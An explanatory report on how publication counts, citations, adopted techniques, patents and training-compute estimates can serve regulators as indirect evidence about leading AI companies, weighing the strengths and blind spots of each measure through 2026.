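# Research metrics and compute data as evidence for overseeing leading AI companies

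## What are research metrics and compute data, and what would a regulator use them for?

Research metrics measure how much a company or laboratory publishes and how often other researchers cite or adopt that work. Compute data record how much calculation goes into building and running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments can use both to oversee frontier AI companies, meaning those whose models are at or near the highest current capability. Several laws now use compute data to decide which developers have extra duties.

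A regulator wants to know how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the making of a biological weapon, and how bad that harm would be. Some industries can quantify such risks. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered similar limits for AI and concluded that nobody could yet rely on them for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A general-purpose model has no single job whose failures an engineer could count. Capability is easier to test than risk, but this is still difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, calls work on threat models nascent and warns that benchmarks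 (standard tests of what a model can do) often miss important capabilities. A regulator therefore has to use things that can be counted, such as research metrics and compute data, as indirect evidence of risk.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out an early plan for doing this systematically. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies a government would now want to measure. They pointed out that governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data, yet learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to track publications, test results and the computing power that papers report. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something,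 from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

Whittlestone and Clark assumed that most of the raw material for their plan was public, and said they did not want governments to gain privileged access to companies' internal information. Five years later, *The Closing Window* asks for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, which is far more intrusive. Whittlestone and Clark also foresaw that their plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body but its numbers never reached the people making a particular decision.

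### Counting papers

A publication metric is the number of papers with authors at a given company. A citation metric is the number of times later papers cite them. For example, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) uses data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, on 66,175 AI publications that appeared between January 2010 and June 2023 and had at least one author at a leading company. It counts each publication's citations in the year it appeared and the three years after, so that older papers don't score higher just because they have had more time to be cited. When people from two companies wrote a paper together, both companies got all of its citations.

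The catalogue is incomplete. It held so little on OpenAI that Cottier and colleagues identified another 82 works by hand. Anthropic was too new to be included in the publication metrics, although the training run for its Claude 2 was by then among the largest known. A paper count is good evidence of who publishes, but how well it indicates who builds the most capable models depends on each company's publishing habits, which can change.

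### Counting computation

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that people use "compute" to mean both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. The usual unit for the amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the speed of calculation rather than the total amount.

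Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP) in a week. About 53,000 such chips would have to run at full speed for a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, set one reporting threshold for models, in total operations, and another for computing clusters, in operations per second. A regulator cannot tell from a cluster's speed whether its owner has trained a large model on it, since the same chips can serve customers.

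Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, on a large and general body of data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, for instance through fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards good answers. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, puts pre-training at roughly 235,000 hours of A100 chip time and post-training at about 4,000. Post-training's share of the operations is even smaller, well under 1% of a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, because chips run far below their peak speed when a model has to generate text during training.

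That ratio does not show how much each stage matters. Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, but they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They recommended counting only pre-training, while the EU's AI Act counts both. The choice has since become more difficult because improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, according to the second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). Counting post-training as well does not necessarily solve the problem, since at EngGPT2's proportions it would barely change the total, however much the model had improved.

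Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses to answer queries, and it is not counted in training compute. A single query needs at most a handful of chips for a few seconds, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use far more in total than training did. Developers and users can also get better answers from the same model by using more inference compute, for example by running a prompt several times and keeping the best result.

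### Indicators, proxies and thresholds

An indicator is a measurable quantity that serves as evidence about something harder to observe. For example, a sudden rise in papers on AI for hacking is an indicator that such tools may be coming. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that a government that noticed such a rise might spend more on cyberdefence. An indicator becomes a proxy when a rule uses it in place of what lawmakers care about, as when a statute refers to training compute because nobody can measure risk reliably.

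*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity more regulatory scrutiny. Its examples from other fields include US labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and bank regulation, which treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important and subjects them to closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

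### Describing, triggering and monitoring

A regulator can use the same figure to describe which companies are at the frontier, trigger a legal duty, or monitor change over time, and each use needs a different standard of proof.

A rough estimate can be good enough for describing the field if it comes with its margin of error. Cottier and colleagues, working from outside OpenAI, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the largest training run up to then. *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts such estimates into three grades of confidence, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate is in the least certain grade because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, so the plausible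 range is about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is precise enough for someone who wants to know which companies deserve attention, because other evidence also put OpenAI near the front, and the researchers can publish a correction if the ranking turns out to be wrong.

The same estimate cannot serve as a trigger for legal duties, because its range includes both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold of 10²⁶ in the revoked US order. On this evidence alone, an official could not establish whether GPT-4 was below both thresholds, between them or above both. A mistake here would also do more harm than one that only requires a correction, because a company would either bear duties it does not owe or escape duties it does.

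The developer knows its own training run much better than any outsider, so the EU's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold. But relying on the developer's own word is risky. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance". They judge a quantity that would trigger a legal duty by how early anyone can know it, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify it.

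Monitoring depends more on consistent estimates than on accurate ones. If every estimate in a database were double the true value, the calculated growth rate would be the same. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a threefold error in one model's figure equals less than ten months of growth, which barely affects a trend measured over a decade. Regulators can also monitor companies as a whole rather than single models. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

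A trend becomes misleading when what gets counted changes. Epoch AI's count of large models includes only those that developers announce publicly and whose compute it can estimate. If companies disclosed less, the trend could flatten while training continued as before, and a government relying only on that trend might relax its oversight at the wrong time.

### The distance between the measure and the danger

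A regulator could not determine a model's risk from its training compute alone, even if the figure were exact and honest. According to Koessler and colleagues, training compute is easy to measure and forecast but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. They describe a model's capabilities as a better proxy that is harder to establish, and estimates of risk itself, which is what matters, as the least reliable. Models trained with the same compute can differ in what they can do, and equally capable models can differ in the harm they make possible, for instance if anyone can download one while the other stays behind a company's controls.

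Bommasani and colleagues add that thresholds impose a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously, a problem that isn't specific to AI. Models trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP are practically the same size, but only the larger crosses the EU's threshold. Thresholds also draw attention to whatever people can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk. The California authors accept this in exchange for a workable rule. They advise starting from the policy's purpose and choosing a quantity that fits it, and they distinguish four families of quantities.

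| Threshold on | What it could count in AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most ten staff need not keep certain injury logs |
| Cost | Training compute | US clean air rules require permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
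| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU puts online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users under greater scrutiny |

Headcount or revenue might be a sensible measure for a law meant to protect start-ups, but headcount is a poor guide for a law about dangerous models. Small companies such as DeepSeek have built very influential models, and a headcount rule would also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Test results and user numbers relate more directly to harm, but they are available later. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can only test a model once it exists and can only count users after release, which is too late to decide whether the developer must take precautions during training.

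This is the main argument for compute, and it supports a limited role. Heim and Koessler think training compute is the most suitable metric available for the purpose, and they want it to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. The results of that examination would decide which safeguards a developer needs. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, and say that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold, partly because developers have been shifting compute from training to inference, which adjusting a training threshold would not account for.

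## How do the leading companies compare on publications, compute and innovations?

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier and colleagues compared companies on publications, citations, number of authors, largest training runs, and how often leading models used the companies' techniques. Their data stop in June 2023, so all the rankings below are historical, and the field has changed since. For example, Google has released the largest number of notable AI models since 2014, but OpenAI released the most in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

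To choose which companies to compare, the researchers scored them on citations to the 100,000 most cited AI and machine learning works in OpenAlex, and on the number of notable AI systems they had in a database from Epoch AI, where all three researchers worked. They put both scores on a common scale, added them up and took the top 25. Citations alone would have left out OpenAI because it was small, and the count of systems alone would have left out SenseTime, a Chinese company that publicised few of its systems. The researchers then dropped two companies that had made the list only because of a single outlier, leaving 23. They kept DeepMind separate from Google, although Alphabet owns both, because DeepMind had long operated with a lot of independence.

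### Publications and citations

Microsoft and Google published far more than the other companies shown here, and OpenAI published the least of all 23 companies. Ranking them by citations per work almost reverses the order.

| Company | AI works, January 2010 to June 2023 | Mean citations per work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
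| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Google and Microsoft still have far more total citations than OpenAI because they publish more. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 430,000 citations for Google, 330,000 for Microsoft and 20,000 for OpenAI. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of publications, but other researchers cited their work much less than the US companies' work.

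To compare companies of different sizes, the study also calculates citations per author. For each year, it divides the citations to papers a company published that year by the number of different people at the company who wrote them. It then averages the yearly results. Suppose a company had 10 publishing researchers in 2018, whose papers drew 200 citations, and 40 in 2019, whose papers drew 400. It would score 20 for 2018 and 10 for 2019, for an average of 15. Dividing the total of 600 citations by the sum of the yearly author counts, 50, would give 12. The study's method weights every year equally, so a year in which a few people wrote one famous paper can raise the score a lot. Staff who don't publish aren't counted, so the company would still score 15 if it also employed 500 engineers who trained models in secret.

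On this measure OpenAI scored 96, DeepMind 47, SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. The other Chinese companies scored far below Google and Microsoft, and Cottier and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a gap in talent between Chinese and US corporate labs. The scores are limited evidence for such a gap. The researchers acknowledge that much Chinese AI research appears in places OpenAlex doesn't cover, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google. Tencent's score also rose from under 10 in 2010–2016 to over 30 in 2017–2023, close to Microsoft's, but an average over the whole period doesn't show this improvement.

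The researchers removed duplicates, which made up 14% of the works on their initial list. They also searched the dataset for 128 company papers that they knew to be about machine learning, and found 125. But coverage was thinner from 2021 on, because Microsoft had stopped updating a catalogue that OpenAlex relied on.

OpenAI's entry needed the most correction. OpenAlex linked only 81 works to the company, although 236 had its name somewhere in the authors' details. The paper that introduced GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, initially had no link to the company. But OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a 2017 version of the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system, because one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had since joined the company. That paper had 18,199 citations. The researchers removed it and added the 82 works mentioned earlier. The additions raised OpenAI's total from about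 13,000 citations to 20,000, but lowered its citations per author from 163 to 96, because the average number of OpenAI authors in a year almost doubled from 16 to 31. OpenAI's score was still about twice DeepMind's, but the added works had lowered it by 40% without any change in the company's research.

Citation counts also depend on the database. The researchers matched 42,255 of their papers to entries in Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, which on average showed 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, but only 1.6 for IBM. If Semantic Scholar is right, the study understates how far OpenAI and DeepMind were ahead. The finding that their papers drew unusually many citations is therefore more reliable than any exact multiple. Counting citations only up to the year after publication made less difference, and the top five companies by total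 citations stayed the same.

### Other counts of company papers

Counts of company papers differ widely between studies. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports 222 papers by Google, whereas Cottier and colleagues found 10,094. Färber and Tampakis used the Microsoft Academic Graph, the catalogue that Microsoft later stopped updating.

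Most of this gap comes from what each team left out. The Microsoft catalogue labelled over 4.4 million papers as AI, but Färber and Tampakis dropped those where the label's confidence score was zero, which left about 520,000. They also dropped papers whose authors they could not match to an institution, papers from before 2012, and any not published in a journal or at a conference. They put the 3,800 papers that company and university researchers wrote together in a separate group, which left about 1,500 papers by companies alone. Cottier and colleagues, by contrast, counted any work with at least one author at a company.

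These choices affect the ranking as well as the totals. Microsoft is first in Cottier and colleagues' count but third in Färber and Tampakis's, where it has 110 papers and IBM has 150. It is second in the *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). In December 2024, the tracker listed 11,213 AI publications for Alphabet, 10,706 for Microsoft and 7,978 for IBM. ETO calls publications, patents and job postings "imperfect proxies" for what companies do, and warns that delays in the data particularly affect new companies.

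The counts agree more closely on how concentrated the field was. In Färber and Tampakis's data, Google wrote about one in seven of the papers with only company authors but received most of the citations to those papers. Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) together received almost 80%. OpenAI was not in the top ten for papers or citations, even though GPT-3 was already well known, so anyone using this study to identify the companies building the largest language models would have missed one of the most important.

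Average citations can also mislead, because a few famous papers attract a large share. A 2018 paper on Google's language model BERT had more than 15,000. Company papers in the dataset averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times as many as university papers, but the average falls to 41.3 without Google's papers. In a separate sample from five major AI conferences, company and university papers had the same median of 5 citations, but a small number of highly cited company papers raised the company average to 80, compared with 24 for university papers.

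Färber and Tampakis therefore also used a score that depends on a paper's rank among all papers. A paper in the bottom half gets 1 point and a paper in the top 1% gets 6, with four steps in between. If p(x) is the share of a group's papers that get x points, the group's score is:

R = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5) + 6·p(6)

A random selection of papers would score 1.91. University papers scored almost exactly that, company papers scored 2.34, and joint company-university papers scored 2.67. Company papers still rank above university papers, but joint papers rank first, even though they averaged fewer citations (70) than papers by companies alone.

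The averages in the table above have the same weakness, especially OpenAI's, which comes from only 163 works. Cottier and colleagues partly addressed this with a statistical test that compares the ranks of individual papers. They found a significant difference between OpenAI's papers and DeepMind's, but not between DeepMind's and SenseTime's.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft published in very different branches of AI. A large, busy branch produces more papers that could cite a company's work, so a company could rank higher on citations because of what it studies. Färber and Tampakis consider citations a good proxy for a paper's scientific relevance, but caution that they don't show whether the paper is plausible, original or useful to society.

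### The largest training runs

The companies rank differently on training compute than on publications. OpenAI had the fewest publications of the 23 companies, but its GPT-4 was the largest known training run, using about three times as much compute as the next largest, Google's PaLM 2. PaLM 2 used an estimated 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, followed by Anthropic's Claude 2 with 4 × 10²⁴. A regulator who looked only at papers would have missed Anthropic, which emerged only in 2021.

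The lead in training compute had changed hands several times. Google's AI labs were ahead for much of the 2010s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, held the record for a time. OpenAI started in 2015 and caught up quickly, helped by a partnership with Microsoft that began in 2019. Meta never had the largest training run. It came closest in May 2022, when its largest run used one-sixth as much compute as the leader's.

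The compute used in Google's largest training run grew about 10 million-fold over 11 years, or a little more than fourfold a year. For OpenAI and Meta, it grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year. The compute used to train notable AI systems in general grew about 4,000-fold in six years, or fourfold a year. A newcomer could therefore catch up with the leaders quickly, and a list of leading companies can go out of date within a few years.

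These figures cover only runs that companies had announced, and many are estimates by outsiders. The margin of error on GPT-4 is so wide that its threefold lead over PaLM 2 may not be real. The evidence that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached a similar scale is much stronger than the evidence for which of them was first. Cottier and colleagues expected that undisclosed runs would make little difference to the overall pattern, but they could not check this.

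### Counting adopted techniques

The last measure, the adoption count, is the number of times a company's published techniques appear in a chosen set of leading models. Here is an invented example with two companies, Alder and Birch, and three models.

| Technique | Introduced by | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| B | Alder | No | Yes | No | 1 |
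| C | Birch | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

The comparison depends on which techniques and models the table includes. Alder has four adoptions and Birch has two, which makes Alder seem twice as influential. But if the table had left out another Birch technique that all three models use, adding it would give Birch five adoptions and put it ahead.

Cottier and colleagues counted how often the developers of the ten largest publicly documented language models had adopted techniques from each company. They took the techniques from a 2023 survey of large language models, keeping the 26 that came from industry and that at least one of the ten models used. They credited each technique to the company behind the earliest paper they found introducing it, then read the papers on the ten models to see which techniques each one used. Developers had adopted Google's techniques 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's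 13 times. DeepMind came after Meta.

Google's 55 adoptions came from 14 techniques, OpenAI's 19 from five and Meta's 13 from three, or about four adoptions per technique for each company. Google is therefore ahead mainly because more of its techniques were on the list. Three of Google's 14 techniques came from one 2017 paper, which introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. The researchers listed the general design, its encoder-decoder version and its method for marking the position of words as separate techniques.

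Some entries were also debatable. The researchers included "prompting for in-context learning" in OpenAI's innovations, which means putting examples of a task into the prompt for the model to imitate. They say that OpenAI and Meta would swap places without it, so this entry accounted for at least 7 of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. The origin of a technique could also be unclear. The researchers credited a 2019 paper with pre-normalization, which makes training more stable, but a later paper that used the technique cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT instead.

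The choice of models probably worked against OpenAI. The researchers left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they worked. None of the ten remaining models came from OpenAI, while six came from Google, DeepMind or Meta. This matters if developers favour their own techniques, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that 5 of the 17 techniques he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came from DeepSeek. He warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work.

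Studies can also reasonably differ on which innovations they list, and therefore on whom they credit. Barnett catalogued 36 techniques used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. Only four of these, including the Transformer, appear by name among Cottier and colleagues' 26, partly because Barnett included ways of spreading training across many chips and left out post-training and prompting. Seven of his 36 techniques came from academic researchers, whose work Cottier and colleagues excluded from their company ranking.

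An adoption count also gives every technique equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without individual techniques and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most techniques reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every tenfold saving counts the same. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352. Adopting DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7.

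The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models far smaller than commercial ones and assumed that developers had followed particular rules for scaling up. But even a much smaller gap would be a problem for the adoption count, which measures how widely ideas are used, not how much difference they made. A model that uses the Transformer adds one point, the same as a model that uses a slightly better way to mark word positions.

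### The value for policy

Cottier and colleagues say their work provides an "empirical basis to inform policy discussions" as governments increase oversight of AI companies. This claim is fair if the work is used as a broad description of the field up to 2023. Google, OpenAI and Meta stand out when the measures are taken together, and Google's large share of citations also appears in Färber and Tampakis's separate data. The study would have been useful to an official deciding which companies to consult in 2023.

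The study is a weaker basis for deciding which companies need oversight, because its measures identify different ones. A regulator using paper counts would have looked first at Microsoft and Google and last at OpenAI. Citations per author would have put OpenAI near the top but still left out Anthropic, and only the compute data identified both. The study does not test whether any of its measures predicts how capable or dangerous a company's models are, so it gives a regulator no way to choose between them when their results differ. The researchers urge particular caution about the adoption count and call their dataset of techniques "just one source of limited evidence".

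Some of the measures also depend more than others on a company's willingness to publish. If a company stopped publishing, its paper count would stop growing and its new techniques could not enter the adoption count, even if its models kept improving. Outsiders can sometimes still estimate its training compute from other information, such as the hardware it uses. Epoch AI, the institute behind the study, now follows the industry mostly through business and computing data. As of November 2026, its *Leading AI companies* page tracks model releases, revenue, funding, staff, spending on compute and the number of chips each company uses.

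## Do publication and innovation measures still describe these companies?

Cottier and colleagues' data end in June 2023. Since then, at least one leading company has reportedly begun to hold papers back, and several have stopped explaining how they train their largest models. This secrecy makes a company look weaker on publication and innovation measures than it is. AI systems have also begun to write research papers in large numbers, so a company can publish more, and look stronger than it is, without hiring anyone.

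### Later and fewer papers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reposted part of the newspaper's text, papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" now wait six months before release, and researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers for general use today.

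All of this comes from one newspaper article and a handful of insiders, so it is better evidence that DeepMind changed its rules than of how many papers the rules stopped. The missing papers also don't seem to be a random sample. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A regulator would particularly want to see such papers.

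The most cited papers provide some evidence of a wider change. Companies wrote 19 of Stanford HAI's 100 most cited AI publications from 2022 but only six from 2024, while their share of notable new models kept growing and passed 90% in 2025. This fits the idea that companies now keep their best work to themselves, but there are other explanations. Stanford HAI counts papers that companies wrote with universities separately. Google had authors on seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, more than the six in the company category, so some of the decline may reflect more joint work. The list is also fixed at 100 papers, so companies' count can fall simply because universities' papers attract more citations.

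A company's paper count is really the product of three quantities:

papers counted = research projects × share published × share the database credits to the company

A company's paper count depends on how many projects it completes, what share of them it publishes, and what share of those papers the database credits to it. Only the number of projects reflects how much research the company does. Suppose a company completes 500 projects in a year and publishes 60% of them, and the database correctly credits 90% of those papers. Its count is 270. Two years later it completes 700 projects but publishes only 30%. If the database still credits 90% of its papers, its count falls by 30%, to 189, even though it did 40% more research. A rival that still completed 500 projects a year and published 60% of them would appear to be well ahead.

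Changes in the database can also affect these measures. In 2024, about 39% of the AI publications in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Cottier and colleagues used, had no author country recorded. Stanford HAI thinks the jump in this share probably reflects a change in the data rather than in the research. Researchers match papers to companies using the same records of authors' institutions that supply the countries, so a new company ranking could have similar gaps.

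A fixed delay distorts a company's paper count less than a refusal to publish does. If the company's output is steady, a six-month embargo lowers the count once, by half a year's worth of the affected papers, and the count then returns to normal. But anyone who relies on papers to learn about new techniques will always be at least six months behind.

### What companies disclose about their models

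The adoption count depends on developers explaining how their models work, which they now do less often. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI classified, 80 were released without their training code and four with open-source training code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of the training run for several of their largest models.

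The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI says these figures probably understate growth because the leading developers have stopped reporting. A new count of how many developers adopt each technique would have the same problem, since it would mainly show which techniques are popular among developers that still publish their methods.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Six companies, including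 Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, did not submit reports, so the researchers collected the information themselves.

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM had the highest score, 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, had the lowest, 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14, but Google lost only six and Anthropic five.

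The fall in the average overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would be between 45 and 46. A change of method had also raised the 2024 scores. The researchers asked companies for reports for the first time that year, and companies responded by revealing new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The small drops for Google and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that either became more secretive. It is much harder to attribute the drops for Meta and Mistral to changes in method.

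The evidence of a real decline is clearest where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, and gave ranges for energy use and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these figures in 2025, although it was still among the three most transparent companies.

A transparency score does not measure capability or risk. IBM ranked first, yet it is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the leading producers of notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects the effort a company put into the exercise. The index is more useful for showing which kinds of evidence regulators cannot expect to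 get from public sources. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about.

Promises and legal duties have not reliably filled these gaps. Google had pledged at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

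The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. They reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and four met their standard. Since small teams managed to comply, the leading companies probably could have too.

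### Papers written by an AI model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. That is more than four times as many works as Cottier and colleagues found for OpenAI in all the years up to June 2023. The company had shared a single AI-generated result in May, the disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had then released ten more, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

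OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At three hours each, the 722 manuscripts would have taken about 2,200 hours, a little over one person's working year. That estimate excludes failed attempts, the few results that needed a different approach, and OpenAI staff's work. Even so, the number of papers is now a poor guide to how many researchers a company has or how hard they work.

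It is also unclear how many papers to count. The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results, and a family can include several proofs of the same statement. Counting families instead of manuscripts would cut the total almost in half. OpenAI released the collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a catalogue that covers only journals and conferences would miss all of it.

A company can also score highly on per-author measures when its listed authors did little of the work. Suppose OpenAI listed five employees as the authors of the whole collection, though they had done little more than choose the problems, and each manuscript received two citations. The collection would score 289 citations per author, three times OpenAI's score in the 2023 comparison.

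Much of the collection has not had independent review. OpenAI supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and said some of the others could contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because reviewers had barely started. Even when a proof passes in Lean, a mathematician still has to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable and the result matters.

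OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results, and the company did not publish its prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some papers may also be of little use to other researchers even if correct. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

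Credit can also be difficult to assign. After OpenAI claimed in September to have solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this. An innovation measure based on who publishes first would credit OpenAI whether or not the allegation is true.

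The release is still useful evidence for a regulator because of what the papers contain, not how many there are. If independent mathematicians confirm even a few of the major results, that will show that OpenAI has an unreleased model with unusual mathematical ability, which hundreds of minor or mistaken papers would not show.

### Patents

Patent counts, another measure of innovation, record inventions for which a patent office has granted exclusive rights for a limited time. Stanford HAI uses a worldwide database from the European Patent Office, which shows 3,866 AI patents granted in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, the latest year available. China received about six times as many as the United States in 2024, but the United States leads on other measures.

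| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 74% | 12% |
| Share of citations from later patents, 2010–2024 | 30% | 52% |
| AI patents still uncited after ten years | 44% | 19% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 30 | 50 |

Patent laws and standards differ between countries, so a Chinese patent and a US patent may not represent the same amount of innovation. Counting citations only partly corrects for this, because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country and researchers dispute how well citations reflect an invention's technical importance.

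Patent counts also favour companies that apply AI to many products over companies that build a few very capable models. Stanford HAI's examples of AI patents include a headset display and a system that maps natural hazards. Denmark's AI patents are mostly about energy and wind power. These inventions may be valuable, but they don't help identify who could train a dangerous general-purpose model.

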